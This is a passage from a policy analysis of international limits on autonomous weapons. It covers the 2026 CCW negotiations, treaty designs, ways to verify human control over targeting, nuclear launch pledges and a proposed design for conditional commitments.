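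A government's vote on a treaty doesn't show which of these situations it is in. Suppose an army has the same payoffs as a bank in the prisoner's dilemma, would obey a ban, and believes that its rival would obey with probability p. Its expected payoff under the ban is 1 + 2p, the same as for a bank that kept its loan officers. Without a ban, both sides delegate and it gets 2, so it supports a ban only if p is above one half. In the assurance game, its expected payoff under the ban is 1 + 3p, so p only has to be above one third. A government can therefore oppose a treaty that it would like everyone to obey, because it expects its rival to cheat.

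Russia explained its position differently at the September meeting, saying that autonomous weapons have "big advantages", that they can reduce harm under the law of war, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. This may reflect a real preference for autonomy, but a government that expected to be bound alone might say the same things to protect its position. The statement is therefore only moderate evidence of what Russia would accept from a treaty it trusted.

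Whether limits can hold probably depends on the weapon. Armies have reasons to want a drone that can destroy a tank despite jamming, whatever their rivals do, and will be hard to dissuade. They may be more willing to give up weapons that roam widely or hunt people, if their rivals do too.

### How one objection can weaken a treaty

Governments negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, and members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Members last adopted a protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

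A group of government experts spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on a draft and, after making concessions, agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument on 4 September 2026. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France listed several missing elements, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Three days before the agreement, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had urged states to keep a requirement that only a human could make such changes. Without that requirement, a commander who approves a search for artillery has less assurance that the weapon won't start searching for something else.

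On 29 October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for the convention's members to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027.

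The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, headlined its count *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

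The members agreed on a two-year mandate for experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterward whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. They also have to settle whether to ban weapons that target people and what human control requires in practice. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a significant step (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). That is fair by the convention's recent standards, since a 2025 meeting of the members lasted 31 minutes, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. But if both timetables hold, the American command will have been operating for over a year before governments decide whether the rules will bind it.

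Consensus gives opponents more power than they need to protect themselves. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, and it takes effect once 20 have done so. Russia could have let the others negotiate a binding protocol and then declined to join. Instead, its objection stopped them from starting negotiations in this forum. Russia may have wanted to avoid being singled out as a state that uses weapons others have banned. India, which builds on the same agreed elements but wants further deliberation, told the September meeting that states should avoid stigmatising new technologies.

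### Four ways to write the limit

The main proposals differ in what states would give up and in how much their rivals could check.

| Design | What states would agree | What a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban some, regulate the rest** | No unpredictable weapons or weapons that target people, and restrictions on others | Warheads, and whom the weapons hit | The same drone may be legal or illegal depending on its software |
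| **Operating limits** | Caps on target types, area, duration and number of attacks | Range, fuel, and where wreckage lands | An update can remove a cap that exists only in software |
| **Voluntary declaration** | Policies for keeping human judgement | Published policies and procedures | A state can ignore it at little cost |
| **Treaty outside the convention** | Binding rules among willing states | Whatever the members agree to open to inspection | The strongest armies may stay out |

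In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports combining the first two designs. It doesn't want to ban every autonomous weapon. In a later working paper, the ICRC (2026) adds that the permitted ones should attack only military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective wherever it is, while a house becomes one only if soldiers use it. A weapon limited to tanks would have to recognise an object, but not judge what people were doing inside a building.

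Limiting the area an autonomous weapon may search measurably reduces wrongful attacks. Suppose there is one civilian lorry for every two square kilometres, and the weapon mistakes 2% of the lorries it detects for military vehicles and attacks them. If it searches 4 square kilometres, it detects two lorries and makes an average of 0.04 wrongful attacks per mission, or one in every 25 missions. If it searches 400 square kilometres, it detects 200 lorries and makes an average of four wrongful attacks per mission, unless it runs out of ammunition or reaches a cap on attacks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the government experts from before the final negotiations, included limits on area, duration and the number of attacks.

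A declaration is much easier to agree on. More than 50 countries have endorsed a political declaration on the military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023. Its recommendations include legal reviews of weapons, training for operators and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Russia and China haven't endorsed it. Declarations can spread good practices among allies, but they do little to reduce the fear that leads a country to delegate decisions to AI, because its enemy hasn't promised anything.

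The News International reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider leaving the consensus forum. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s and completed a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. South Africa wants binding negotiations on autonomous weapons but warned in September against moving them out of the existing convention, because it brings together states with different security interests. A treaty without the main military powers could change what smaller armies buy and what companies sell them, but it wouldn't reassure a country that borders Russia.

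### Why a ban on blinding lasers lasted and a rule for submarines didn't

The ICRC cites a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as proof that states can ban a weapon before it spreads. The protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspectors, yet armies haven't used such weapons widely. The ban has probably held because an army that gives up these lasers loses little even if its rival cheats, since a soldier close enough to blind an enemy can usually shoot him.

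The 1936 London protocol on submarines required much more. It forbade a submarine to sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. To comply, a submarine generally had to surface, where guns and aircraft could destroy it. Germany, Britain and the United States all accepted the rule, but each sank merchant ships without warning in the Second World War. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered its submarines to do so. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal declined to base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the rule, partly because the British and American navies had broken it too.

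Neither agreement had inspectors, so inspections can't explain their different outcomes. Armies gave up very little under the laser ban, while the submarine rule took away the submarine's main advantage, its ability to attack unseen. A treaty that required a live radio link for every drone strike would resemble the submarine rule, because armies would have to rely on links that enemies can jam. A ban on drones that hunt people over wide areas would be less demanding, but armies would still give up more than they did under the laser ban. Drones that find their own targets are already useful, and companies and armies are developing them quickly. In August 2026, the UN and the ICRC described "a race toward greater autonomy" as already under way, according to PBS.

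### What could a rival verify?

A drone that waits for a person to choose each target can have the same body, camera and computer chip as one that chooses for itself, so inspecting the hardware may not show which kind it is. Even after inspectors approved a factory's drones, an engineer could change them all with a software update. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to check whether a person or a drone selected a target.

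Wreckage provides some evidence of whether an operator controlled a drone. If a recovered drone has no radio receiver, nobody could have given it an order after launch. If it has one, the operator still may not have used it. Similarly, when a drone hits a moving vehicle deep inside a jammed area, it may have selected the vehicle itself or followed one that an operator chose before losing the link. Physical limits are easier to confirm. A drone with ten minutes of battery life can't search for an hour, whatever its software permits.

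Sealed records could help inspectors check who chose a target. Each weapon would log who selected the target and when. At the end of each day, the army would send a neutral body a cryptographic hash of its logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. The logs would stay secret. After a disputed attack, the army would hand over the relevant log, and inspectors could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. They couldn't tell whether the original entry was true or whether the army had left some weapons out.

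These methods could catch a careless cheat and make a large secret programme risky, because its members would have to keep faking records while the enemy collected wreckage from their weapons. They couldn't rule out a few units switching off the human check the night before an offensive. A limit on autonomous weapons can therefore hold only if armies could tolerate a rival breaking it occasionally. How much a violation would help one side and hurt the other matters more than in a missile treaty, because inspectors can count missiles.

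### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches

Governments have found it easier to promise that people will control nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower, because it doesn't mention the information a president would rely on.

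Nuclear powers also face different incentives from forces on a battlefield. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can still retaliate after an attack, so it gains little by letting a computer launch in seconds. It also has good reason to want its rival to keep people in charge, because a false alarm on either side could destroy both. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Nuclear powers are therefore usually close to an assurance game, in which each side prefers to keep people in charge as long as the other does.

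A pledge that nobody can verify can still help in an assurance game, because neither side gains much by breaking it. But a country has more reason to break it if it fears that an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to ensure retaliation in that case. Nuclear pledges are therefore weak evidence that states could agree on limits for drones, but better evidence that governments should begin with the decisions they least want to delegate.

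### A design for weapons

A workable design would combine two kinds of rules. A national approval requirement would apply immediately, whatever other countries did. An international limit would bind a country only once the rivals it worried about had accepted the same limit. This combination is a proposal, but its parts already exist.

Each country would name a body outside the units that want the weapon, with the power to refuse it. Approval would cover specified targets, areas and error rates. Engineers could update the software after tests without new approval, as long as the weapon stayed within those bounds. The army would need new approval to search a larger area or let one person supervise more drones. This would allow the rapid learning that Bondar and Mande want and cover staffing changes, which the American directive leaves out.

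The body would also have to record its answers to the counterfactual test and to the question about a common rule. It could share these answers with a legislative committee while keeping them secret from the enemy. If the body recorded in most of its approvals that the country would prefer a common ban, the country's diplomats would have a good reason to seek one.

The international limit would ban autonomous weapons that seek out people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, within caps on area, duration and the number of attacks. Automatic defences against incoming missiles would stay legal. Drones that follow a target a person has selected would also stay legal, because they recover much of the effectiveness that jamming takes away.

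A count of signatures would be a poor trigger for this commitment, because ninety-eight states could join without any of them having an army that the United States or Russia fears. Each country could instead name the rivals that must join before it is bound. Suppose A will accept the limit if B does, B will accept it if both A and C do, and C will accept it if A does. None of them would go first, but if all three sign, the limit binds them all on the same day. If C stays out, B isn't bound, and so neither is A. A government that didn't want a treaty could list rivals that would never join, but it would have to do so in public.

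The existing convention already follows this logic to a small extent, since its protocols don't bind a member when it fights an enemy that has neither accepted nor applied them. But that exemption applies only in wartime, and the pressure to build autonomous weapons begins years earlier, so a new agreement would also need to cover development and purchases.

If a member broke the limit, an independent panel would have a few days to examine the wreckage and sealed logs. The other members could then suspend the part that the member had broken. Each suspension would end after 90 days unless a named minister renewed it. As with the banks, restraint lasts only if cheating is discovered before the cheater gains from it.

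### Objections from military necessity

The most serious objection is that a country facing defeat will break any limit that could save it. A government that expects to lose its capital next month has little reason to fear retaliation next year, and few people would blame it for defending itself. The submarine rule failed for a similar reason. Narrowing the limit reduces this problem, because a country would gain less by breaking it, but doesn't eliminate the problem. If autonomous weapons that hunt infantry could stop an invasion, Ukraine would probably use them even if a treaty banned them.

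Outnumbered countries can also object that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would hurt a small army using drones to stop large numbers of attacking soldiers more than it would hurt the attacker. Negotiators could respond by letting the small army keep drones that finish an attack on a soldier whom a person has selected. These would help it less than fully autonomous drones, because someone would still have to find each attacker. Exempting a country's own territory from the ban would be a worse solution, because invading armies usually claim to be defending something, and the civilians most at risk often live on the defender's side.

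Commanders also fear being caught unprepared. If a rival suddenly abandons the limit, an army that has never built such weapons may need years to catch up. The GGE on LAWS draft would partly address this for weapons that can't comply with the law of war by letting states keep the minimum number they need for training and countermeasures. The same allowance could apply to weapons that hunt people. It would reassure armies that intend to keep the limit, but it would also give trained crews and tested software to any army planning to break it. Negotiators would have to accept some of this risk, because an army with no knowledge of these weapons couldn't defend itself against them.

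Recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty show that countries can deliberately abandon a limit under pressure from a rival. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Their parliaments voted on the decision, and each country had to give six months' notice. The decision may harm civilians for decades, but voters know who made it, and a later parliament can vote to give up mines again.
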